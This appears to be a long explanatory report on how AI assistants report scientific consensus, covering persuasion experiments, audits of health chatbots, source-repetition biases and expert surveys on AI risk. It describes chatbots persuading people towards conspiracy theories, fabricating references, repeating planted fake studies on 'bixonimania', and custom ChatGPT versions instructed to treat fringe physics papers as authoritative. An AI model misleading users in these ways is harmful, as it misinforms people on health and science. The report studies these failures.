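In a set of experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had AI models argue either for it or against it. On average, the models raised belief about as much as they lowered it, so their persuasive power mostly didn't favour the truth, which makes it more worrying. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions. Political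 identity made no reliable difference, another result we wouldn't expect from Kahan's theory.

More encouragingly, an instruction to use only accurate information greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories and left the case against them about as effective as before. GPT-5.2, one of the four newer models tested, mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories and often argued against them. Corrections also left people more sceptical of the theory than they had been at the start.

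Even an accurate model could mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a similar warning about election chatbots, that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". For example, an assistant could accurately report how many signatories the discredited climate petition claims, but give a false picture of expert opinion by leaving out the surveys of climate scientists.

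A chatbot can also sway people when the right answer isn't in dispute. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was no weaker when it was presented as a bank's and the bank's interest was disclosed, which counts against the idea that people always resist an AI once they know whose interests it serves.

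So supporters of the gateway belief model can't treat a change in belief as a sign that an assistant has informed someone. Kerr and Wilson's results with a made-up figure for GM food had already suggested this.

### One mistake, many listeners

Luettgau and colleagues estimate that up to 13% of eligible British voters, or about 6 million of 48 million people, used chatbots for political information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. If one assistant wrongly told 6 million people that experts agreed on something, and the statement had the average effect of a consensus message (about 3 percentage points), nearly 200,000 people would change their minds because of the mistake. That would shift opinion across the whole electorate by 0.4 percentage points, far too little for a poll to detect.

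Supporters of consensus messages can fairly reply that the same arithmetic applies to true statements. An assistant that never mentioned the climate consensus would leave millions of people with a false idea of it, and that wouldn't show up in a poll either. But an assistant's false claims are harder to discover than a newspaper's, partly because the assistant answers people privately and may word each answer differently.

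A second opinion from another assistant helps less than it seems to, because assistants can share the same mistakes. Suppose three assistants are each wrong about expert agreement on 10% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on one question in 1,000. But if half of each assistant's mistakes come from the same misleading web pages, all three will be wrong on about 50 in 1,000. Someone reassured by their agreement would be treating it as independent confirmation, which is the error critics warn about with scientists who share a funder.

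*Truthful AI* (2021) raised the related worry that any mechanism for deciding what counts as true will make errors. If developers entrench such a mechanism, political capture or inertia could make its errors hard to correct. The paper proposes that rules for AI should aim to prevent egregious falsehoods but leave models free to suggest unconventional theories, as long as they stay truthful. In the ulcer example, an assistant could then explain the case for bacteria alongside the majority view, but could not call the matter closed.

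One advantage of central control is that a developer that discovered a false consensus claim could correct the answer for every future user within days, far faster than the World Health Organization corrected its claim about airborne COVID-19. But this wouldn't help people who had already heard the false claim. The corrections that worked so well for Costello and colleagues went to each misled person straight after the conversation. Assistants that remember past conversations could in principle do something similar by telling a returning user that an earlier answer about what experts think was wrong.

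## Whether assistants report expert agreement accurately

An assistant can correct its earlier claims about experts only if it can find out what experts think. When it writes "nearly all climate scientists agree", it may be repeating a phrase common in its training text or summarising the few pages its search returned. Either method usually gives the right answer on famous questions. But the number of pages that make a claim is a poor guide to how many experts accept it, and users can also sway an answer by revealing their own opinions.

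### Repetition and agreement

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models respond when two sources contradict each other. They attributed conflicting claims to fictional sources, and made the claims about fictional people, buildings and companies so that the models couldn't already know the answers. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. But the preference could reverse when the researchers repeated the claim from the less credible source.

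Both habits could mislead an assistant's users. A preference for government sources would have favoured the CDC's page on vaccines and autism even after the page was rewritten, and a preference for repeated claims favours whoever publishes a claim the most times.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models read documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. With only one or two documents, distinct evidence was needed to change the models' answers. As the number of documents grew, paraphrases of the same evidence became more effective than new evidence. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites a similar finding that verbatim repetition from one source sways models about as much as real agreement between several sources.

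Chatbots may repeat a claim that appears in only a few places if nobody has contradicted it. In 2024 researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania", supposedly caused by too much screen time, and put fake studies of it online. The studies mentioned a nonexistent university and included the line "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were telling users about the condition as if it were real, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026).

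How much a repeated claim should count depends on how closely the reports are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates this for reports that are each right 65% of the time. The table uses the paper's figures to work out how sure a reader should be of a claim if she starts out 50% sure and then reads three reports supporting it, all from one source.

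| Correlation between the reports' errors | Independent reports they are worth | How sure she should be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues gave four recent models six reports from two sources and told them how closely the reports were related. They then added an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, the instruction made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol worse, and their answers were typically about 21 percentage points from the correct probability. A perfect calculator following the same instruction would have lost almost exactly as much accuracy, so these two models must have been nearly perfect without it. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but it did better when they were copies.

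So the strongest models can avoid double counting if someone tells them how their sources are related. This experiment didn't test whether they can work that out themselves, as an assistant searching the web must. For example, an assistant might need to recognize that ten news articles about a vaccine all rely on one press release.

### Fringe physics

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, say that assistants mostly get established science right because mainstream work dominates online writing about technical subjects. Two physicists marked ChatGPT 5.1's answers to 11 questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Every mark was between 6 and 10 out of 10.

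The two physicists disagreed most when scoring ChatGPT's answer on whether a deeper law could explain the constant. One gave it 6 and the other gave it 10. Their own answer was that nobody knows yet. ChatGPT's answer, in summary, was that physicists haven't explained the constant but could probably derive it from a deeper theory. The first part is accurate, but the second is a prediction that goes beyond what physicists have established.

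Collins and colleagues then built two customised versions of ChatGPT. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, a website for alternative theories, and instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. These versions scored between 0 and 2. One replied that the fine-structure constant can be derived from the best way to pack spheres, although physicists know of no such connection.

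The customised versions show how easily someone could build an assistant that misreports a consensus. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the researchers did the rest through ChatGPT's ordinary web interface without retraining the model. The answers were fluent and detailed, and team members who weren't physicists couldn't have spotted the errors without help. Because the customised versions were following instructions, their answers aren't evidence that ChatGPT can't tell fringe physics from the mainstream.

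Unmodified models also missed facts that specialists know but outsiders rarely discuss. The researchers asked several models to write up an imaginary discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. In it, a neutron star ten times as massive as the sun orbited a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two models mentioned that neutron stars can't be that heavy, and none mentioned that LIGO couldn't have detected such a pair.

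### What audits have found

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 health questions each in February 2025 and published the results in *BMJ Open* in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, says the raters paid particular attention to false balance.

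Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Grok's answer on COVID-19 vaccines had "elements of false balance", because it implied a debate over whether the vaccines protect people from severe illness. Andrew Dessler noticed the same fault in Grok's answers about the climate. But the 49.6% of answers found problematic also include inaccurate and incomplete ones, so the figure isn't a rate of false balance. Pharmacy Business reported that nearly half the answers were problematic because they presented a false equivalence, which goes further than BMJ Group's description.

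Tiller and colleagues designed their questions to push chatbots towards bad advice. One asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, so a chatbot that accepted the premise was likely to give a bad answer. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended questions. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how often chatbots give problematic answers in ordinary use.

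The audit also tested old models. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists them as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. That version of ChatGPT dates from November 2022, so the audit is weak evidence about the assistants people use in December 2026.

Newer assistants have done better on easier tests. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury. Four of those answers came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Each chatbot gave only 11 answers, so even one that made mistakes in 20% of its answers would have about a 9% chance of making none in the test.

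Invented references are a more persistent problem. An assistant can make a consensus statement more credible by naming a survey, but only if the survey exists. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that ChatGPT 5.2 fabricated between 18% and 50% of its references when asked about rosacea, a skin condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less helpful but less misleading than inventing them.

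Laily (2026) reports a more reassuring result in *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (*JMIR Public Health and Surveillance*). Laily's team held eight conversations about the vaccine with ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and a medical chatbot called Docus. Some questions came from a scale that measures belief in vaccine conspiracies, such as the idea that drug companies cover up the dangers. None opposed vaccination, and the researchers found no errors in the statistics the chatbots gave.

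This study and Tiller's both tested DeepSeek V3 in February 2025, so newer models can't fully explain the different results. Subject and scoring probably matter more. In Tiller's audit, assistants also did best on vaccines, and they did worst on nutrition. Assistants can draw on clear statements about vaccines from many health bodies, but they have less guidance on questions such as which supplements are best.

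Laily's scoring was also generous, because the researchers counted a neutral stance as consistent with the scientific consensus, and neutral was Claude's most common stance. A neutral answer is reasonable for someone deciding whether to get vaccinated, but it could be false balance if she asks whether the safety data are fake. A provaccine answer can be wrong too, since doctors advise against another dose for people who have had a life-threatening allergic reaction to a previous one.

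Fewer audits check whether assistants claim a consensus that doesn't exist. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated test in which one AI asks another about disputed subjects, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation. The test looks for subjects on which more than a third of the answers contain no hedging. Counting hedges is a crude measure, because "vaccines may possibly cause autism" contains two hedges and is still misleading. Any such test also has to include settled questions, or an assistant could pass by hedging every answer.

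### When the user is sceptical

Users often reveal what they think when they ask a question. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether this makes models back away from the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The models were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, all small enough to run on a single powerful computer. Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Each prompt had neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical versions.

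Cheon reports 135,000 single-turn answers, but the paper's breakdown (three models, three subjects and 22,500 conditions) multiplies to 202,500. The main measure was how often an answer used wording that asserts a consensus, adjusted for the answer's length.

On climate change, none of the models backed away from the consensus when the user was sceptical. Llama's rate of consensus wording nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Qwen's rose by 0.054 and Mistral's hardly changed. Users who expressed concern without scepticism had almost no effect, so the models weren't just reacting to strong feelings. A separate AI judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and picked the one written for the sceptic as more assertive 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the difference was real but often subtle.

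Llama behaved differently on vaccines. The table gives the change in its consensus wording between the neutral and strongly sceptical prompts.

| Type of prompt | Climate change | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about an established fact | +0.112 | +0.049 |
| States a myth | +0.133 | −0.050 |

When a sceptical user stated a vaccine myth, Llama asserted the consensus less than it did with a neutral user. That is the worst time to do so, although the measure counts wording and doesn't show that Llama endorsed the myth. A judge also scored answers from 0 to 3 for accuracy and false balance, and those scores barely changed when users were sceptical. Qwen's answers to factual questions about vaccines changed about as much as its answers about climate, so a retreat from the consensus on vaccines isn't inevitable.

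The rise on climate change isn't obviously good either, because the extent of agreement among climate scientists doesn't depend on who is asking. An assistant can reasonably mention the consensus more often to someone who seems not to know about it, but one that becomes more insistent whenever a user expresses doubt is getting close to the persuasion that OpenAI's rules prohibit.

Longer conversations changed the pattern again. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama became less assertive about facts but more assertive in correcting myths. Qwen became less assertive overall, while Mistral, which had hardly reacted to single questions, became more assertive. Cheon treats these results as a demonstration because they rest on few items.

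Cheon also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt was neutral or strongly sceptical. They were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral stayed steady because its internal activity barely reflected the scepticism, which would explain why it reacted once the pressure built up. This explanation is tentative because the confidence intervals imply only about 50 test cases per model, and an experiment that altered Llama's internal activity was inconclusive.

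Cheon leaves open whether frontier models behave the same way. The method carries over to them, but the sizes and directions of these effects probably don't, since they differed between three small models and between subjects within Llama. A developer that tests its assistant only with single questions about the climate could miss a weakness that appears with questions about vaccines or on the fifth turn of a conversation.

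### Using models to measure agreement

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested whether models can identify how confident experts are in a statement. The experts who write IPCC reports label many statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the labels on 300 statements and asked models to supply them.

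| Who supplied the labels | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Three educated non-experts | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

Most of the models overestimated the experts' confidence, particularly on statements the experts had labelled low or medium confidence, which is a mild form of manufactured consensus. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash longer to reason made its overconfidence worse. Search helped a lot, perhaps because the model could find the labelled sentence in the published report. If so, the 89.3% measures its ability to look up an assessment rather than to judge evidence, but an assistant should look up the assessment when one exists.

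Often there is no assessment to look up. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, built a system called ProClaim to establish from published papers whether experts accept a claim. It works in rounds:

- It searches for papers, sometimes after breaking the claim into smaller ones.
- It extracts relevant facts and records whether each supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
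- A separate program scores whether the collected evidence is sufficient. If not, ProClaim uses what it has found to plan another search, up to a limit of four rounds.
- It answers that experts support the claim or reject it, or that the matter is uncertain.

The researchers tested ProClaim on 718 claims from molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, such as whether a particular object is a planet. They took the correct answers from databases that specialists maintain. ProClaim matched the database on 73% of the claims, compared with 68% for Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose AI agents. The results for each database imply that ProClaim gave no verdict on about one claim in eight and was wrong on about one in seven. When it gave a verdict, it was right about 83% of the time.

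These claims are harder than most questions people ask an assistant. For three of the five databases, the researchers had removed any claim that a model could answer correctly without searching. The systems ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched off, so a current frontier model might do better. Still, an error rate of one in six is too high for an assistant to announce a consensus based on such a search alone.

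A model that relied on a quick search, reading five retrieved abstracts, did worse. It agreed with the experts only 52% of the time on 406 of the molecular biology claims. It too often concluded that experts rejected a claim, because it treated a lack of explicit support as evidence against the claim. Scientists seldom restate what their field takes for granted, as the count of climate abstracts showed, so an assistant that searches briefly could wrongly infer that they disagree with a claim they simply didn't mention.

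Models can also map a field that has no consensus. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) studied high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory can't explain. They selected the most-cited tenth of each year's papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025, about 18,000 papers. A model then scored how strongly each paper supported each of nine proposed mechanisms, on a scale from 0 to 5, using 25 expert-labelled examples.

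Only 5,446 papers, about 30%, supported any of the mechanisms, which is close to the share of climate abstracts that took a position. Physicists at first favoured the mechanism in which vibrations of the material pair up its electrons, but as they discovered new materials, their support split among several mechanisms. An assistant could use a map like this to tell someone which explanations physicists take seriously and how opinion has shifted, without saying which explanation is correct.

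To check the method, Cheng and colleagues rescored 50 papers after rewording the instructions, changing the model's settings and substituting other models. The overall pattern held, though scores varied most between models. These checks measure consistency but not accuracy, because a model can misread a paper the same way every time. Choosing papers by citations also favours established views, and might once have hidden the case that bacteria can cause ulcers.

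Using several different models reduces errors. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) compared models' assessments of papers with those of human reviewers. Running one model five times gave 89.2% agreement with the reviewers, while a majority vote among five different models gave 93.3%. The vote cut disagreements by more than a third but did not correct mistakes that most of the models shared.

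Even 93.3% accuracy would be too low to measure a near-unanimous consensus without further checks. Suppose 97% of papers endorse a claim, 3% reject it, and models misclassify 6.7% of each group. The measured agreement would be 0.97 × 0.933 + 0.03 × 0.067, or about 91%, and most of the papers classified as rejecting the claim would actually endorse it. Correcting this takes fairly little work, because people need to reread only the roughly 9% of papers classified as rejecting it.

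### Consensus claims that go out of date

Until November 2026, an assistant could correctly say that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An assistant trained before then and answering from memory would still call the hypothesis unproved, consistent with all its training data on the subject.

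Web search should solve this, but the assistant also has to weigh what it finds. Sources described the hypothesis as unproved for more than a century and have described it as proved for only a few weeks, so a model that treats repetition as agreement could repeat the older claim. It needs to check the dates of its sources.

When Laily's team asked the chatbots in February 2025 how recent their information was, Claude gave a date four months earlier, DeepSeek eight months and Docus sixteen. Sources can also disappear when the science hasn't changed. Several of the chatbots' links to CDC pages no longer worked when the researchers checked them, possibly because the agency had reorganised its website under the new administration.

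The risk that an assistant will report an outdated consensus depends on how much evidence it would take to change experts' minds. One proof can settle an open problem in mathematics overnight, and in early 2020 a few months of evidence changed what scientists thought about how COVID-19 spreads. No single study could overturn the evidence that humans are warming the planet. An assistant that can't search for every answer should therefore prioritize searches about open problems and new diseases.

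## Ways to word the answer, tried on vaccines and on AI risk

An assistant that knows what experts think can simply say that scientists agree, or it can report who reached the conclusion, when, and about what. It can also explain the evidence and then mention the agreement, or explain the evidence without mentioning the experts. Here is how each version might answer "Do vaccines cause autism?"

| Wording | Sample answer |
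|---|---|
| Bare declaration | No. Scientists agree that vaccines do not cause autism. |
| Attributed report | The World Health Organization's committee on vaccine safety reviewed 31 studies in late 2025 and concluded that they show no causal link between vaccines and autism. It had reached the same conclusion three times before. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website in November 2025 to say that studies haven't ruled out a link, but no new study had found one. |
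| Evidence first, then agreement | No. Researchers have looked for a link many times without finding one, including in a 2025 study of aluminium in vaccines that covered more than 1.2 million Danish children. They haven't tested every infant vaccine separately. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 studies that year and also found no causal link. The CDC's website has cast doubt on this since November 2025, but not because of new evidence. |
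| Evidence alone | No. Researchers have looked for a link many times without finding one, including in a 2025 study of aluminium in vaccines that covered more than 1.2 million Danish children. They haven't tested every infant vaccine separately. |

### What each side would object to

Everyone in the debate could object to the bare declaration. Supporters of the gateway belief model would want a number, since the climate message without one hardly changed beliefs. Pearce and colleagues would ask which scientists agree and how anyone knows. Kahan might object least, since the wording doesn't insult anyone. But a user who has seen the CDC's page knows that an official body disagrees. The answer doesn't help her decide which to believe, so she may conclude that the assistant has picked a side.

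The attributed report deals with Pearce and colleagues' question, because the user can look up the committee and see what it reviewed. Supporters of the gateway model would still want a percentage, but there isn't a good one to give, because the 90% in van der Linden's vaccine experiment is about safety in general. Kahan could object that the answer relies on the World Health Organization, which some Americans distrust, and his experiment with invented experts suggests those people would discount its conclusion. The report also doesn't quite answer the user's question about what vaccines do, because it gives only a committee's conclusion when the evidence is strong enough for a plain "no".

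In the evidence-first answer, the assistant says "no" and gives a reason. Gateway supporters might worry that some readers will stop before they reach the agreement near the end, though that risk is small in a five-sentence answer. The critics could point out that the assistant made its own hidden judgement when it chose the Danish study out of dozens. Kahan would probably cut the sentence about the CDC because it brings a political fight into an answer about medicine. The sentence seems worth keeping, since a user who later found the CDC's page would wonder why the assistant hadn't mentioned it.

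An answer that gives only the evidence, without mentioning the experts, avoids any argument about who may speak for them. Supporters of the gateway belief model would object that it leaves out the consensus, and Miller could add that the experts' agreement is itself part of the evidence. Kahan has no particular reason to expect the evidence to work better on its own, because the Americans who knew most about science were the most divided over climate change.

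Of the four answers, the evidence-first one is best for this question. A shorter version would be enough for most people: "No. Researchers have looked many times and found no link, and the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reached the same conclusion after reviewing 31 studies in 2025."

### Explaining what a consensus is

Nobody has compared these four answers in an experiment, but one study tested adding an explanation of why agreement matters. *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with more than 1,500 American adults who held a false belief about either GM food or climate change. In the two-step version, participants first saw an infographic about the value of scientific consensus and how to recognise one, then read a news article about a consensus that contradicted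 their belief.

On GM food, the two steps corrected more misperceptions than telling people the consensus alone, and the researchers consider the evidence strong. On climate change, the results were unclear. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding ‘Scientific Consensus’ May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs, but Not Climate Change*, van Stekelenburg suggests this is because Americans trust climate scientists less than biomedical scientists. That is plausible, since learning why agreement matters won't help much if you think the scientists who agree are biased.

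If trust is the explanation, results for vaccines should look more like those for GM food than those for climate. The Polish experiments on COVID-19 vaccines cast doubt on this, because telling people about a medical consensus didn't reliably change their beliefs. Critics of the two-step study also expected GM food to be unusual, and their *Letter to the Editors of Psychological Science* (2021) argues that explanations like those in the study are unlikely to correct false beliefs in most areas of science. The students in New Zealand showed the same pattern with a plain consensus message, so beliefs about GM food may just be easier to change.

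Everyone in the two-step experiments already held the false belief, but someone who asks an assistant about vaccines is more likely to be unsure. The assistant could therefore save the explanation for a user who asks why she should care what a committee thinks. One sentence might be enough: "Researchers in different countries, working with different data, have kept getting the same answer, which would be unlikely if vaccines caused autism."

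Another argument for the explanation, which Young reports for the British Psychological Society, is that it gives people a skill rather than telling them what to believe. This makes it a better fit than repeating a percentage for OpenAI's rule against persuading users. Someone who has learned to recognise a consensus is also better able to notice when experts don't have one.

### Admitting uncertainty

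The evidence-first answer includes the caveat that researchers haven't tested every infant vaccine separately. On average, this caveat probably wouldn't make people trust the answer less, though a cautious developer might want to cut it in case it did. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that compared messages with and without a statement of uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 found none individually.

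The kind of uncertainty seems to matter, though. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 48 experiments and distinguished several kinds, including gaps in knowledge, margins of error and disagreement among experts. Most of the harmful effects came from disagreement among experts. By that standard, the sentence about untested vaccines is fairly safe because it describes a gap in knowledge. The sentence about the CDC is riskier, and it needs its second half, which explains that the agency's change of position didn't follow from new evidence.

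With some subjects an assistant can't avoid the risky kind, because the disagreement is the main thing it has to report.

### What AI researchers have answered

No organisation's verdict on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is generally accepted in the field, so an assistant asked what experts think has to work from surveys. The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to support opposite answers.

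In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 2,778 who took part were 15% of those contacted. A random subset of 1,321 estimated the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

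An assistant could accurately report the answers to this question in very different ways. It could say "researchers put the risk at 5%" (the median), "researchers put the risk at 16%" (the mean), or "47% of researchers see at least a 10% chance". The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures.

The median is also less reliable than it looks. Another random group was asked a narrower question, about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. Their median was 10%, higher than the first group's, although a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. This is probably because people answer in round numbers. In the first group 47% said 10% or more, compared with 51% in the second, and that difference, small enough to be chance, moved the median from one round number to the next.

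Some researchers object to the whole approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Another critic in the article complained that the survey had left out conferences on AI ethics. The surveyors reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four different wordings got similar answers. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from one odd phrase, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, because all four wordings raised extinction with people who might not have brought it up themselves.

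O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) let researchers name their own concerns. The central question in their survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", with a blank space for the answer. They emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% finished it.

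Existential risk came up in about 3% of the 3,718 written answers, well behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). The exact share depends on what counts as existential risk, because the full table in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) has separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk (3.4%) gives at most 10.4%, since one answer could fall into several categories.

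The two surveys are consistent, since a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance that AI will end in disaster and still worry most about fake news, which she can already see. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list. An assistant that quoted only the 5% would make researchers sound more preoccupied with extinction than they are, while quoting the 3% alone would make them sound as if they had dismissed it.

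Each team also has a point of view. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the first survey. O'Donovan and colleagues describe existential risks as speculative and want policymakers to focus on other things. These facts help explain each team's choice of question, but they don't make the numbers wrong.

### Which experts, and which catastrophe

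On climate change, agreement rises with expertise, so a stricter definition of "expert" makes the consensus clearer. With AI, it isn't obvious which expertise counts. People who train models know how they work, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are not experts in forecasting or in the non-technical factors that will affect what happens. The table shows what several groups have said. The 2022 figures come from other teams' surveys that Grace and colleagues summarise.

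| Group | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | Median 3% |
| Existential risk specialists, 2022 | The same | Median 4.75% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
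| Experts on a forecasting panel, 2026 | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| US national security professionals, 2026 | AI causes at least 10 million deaths | 40% saw at least a 5% chance |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction at about a twelfth of the estimate from specialists in existential risk. Someone could argue that the superforecasters are the real experts because this is a forecast, or that the specialists are because they have thought about the problem for longest. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Thinking about the risk may make people take it more seriously, or people who take it seriously may spend more time thinking about it. The specialists' median is also uncertain because there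 were only 15 of them, and its confidence interval runs from about 2% to 14%.

How researchers recruit experts can largely determine the answer they get. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. This is sensible for ranking risks, but it leaves out people who considered the risks and decided to work on something else. Self-selection can have a much bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question as the 2023 survey. The median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. A careless report of "a survey at Harvard" could make that audience sound like a panel of experts.

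The definition of a catastrophe changes the answer even more than the choice of experts. The forecasting panel in the table is LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

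The same panel therefore considers a catastrophe likely or unlikely depending on how many deaths the definition requires. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, slightly more than the experts, and the public gave it only 35%. An assistant that relied on the 2022 figures, in which forecasters were less worried about AI than specialists, would wrongly expect the superforecasters' estimate to be lower than the experts' here.

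Even researchers have trouble deciding what counts as catastrophic. In the study of 272 experts, researchers first planned to include any financial loss above $10 billion. They raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot because estimates of the damage AI already causes were above $10 billion.

### Two international assessments

On climate change, an assistant can cite the IPCC. Two bodies now do similar work on AI, but both are new and neither has the IPCC's standing.

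The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) had over 100 expert contributors, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. On loss of control, meaning AI systems that nobody can rein in, it finds that the relevant capabilities have improved in tests. For instance, some models can now tell a test from real use. But it concludes that there is still too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's capabilities will lead to a loss of control. It also notes that researchers lack detailed models of how this might happen, and that it is hard to say how capable a system would have to be before safeguards should become mandatory.

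Those gaps are where experts disagree. Two researchers can accept every test result in the report and still disagree about the risk, because the results don't establish how future systems will behave and each researcher has to rely on judgement for the rest. An assistant can explain this in a sentence, which is more useful to the user than saying that "experts are divided".

The newer body is the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Two of the members are nonetheless American. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists without recommending policies. Its first full report should be ready for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according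 to CADE, a project on digital governance.

So far, the United Nations has published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). The panel warns that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The report represents a broad consensus among the panel's members, though none has to endorse every point.

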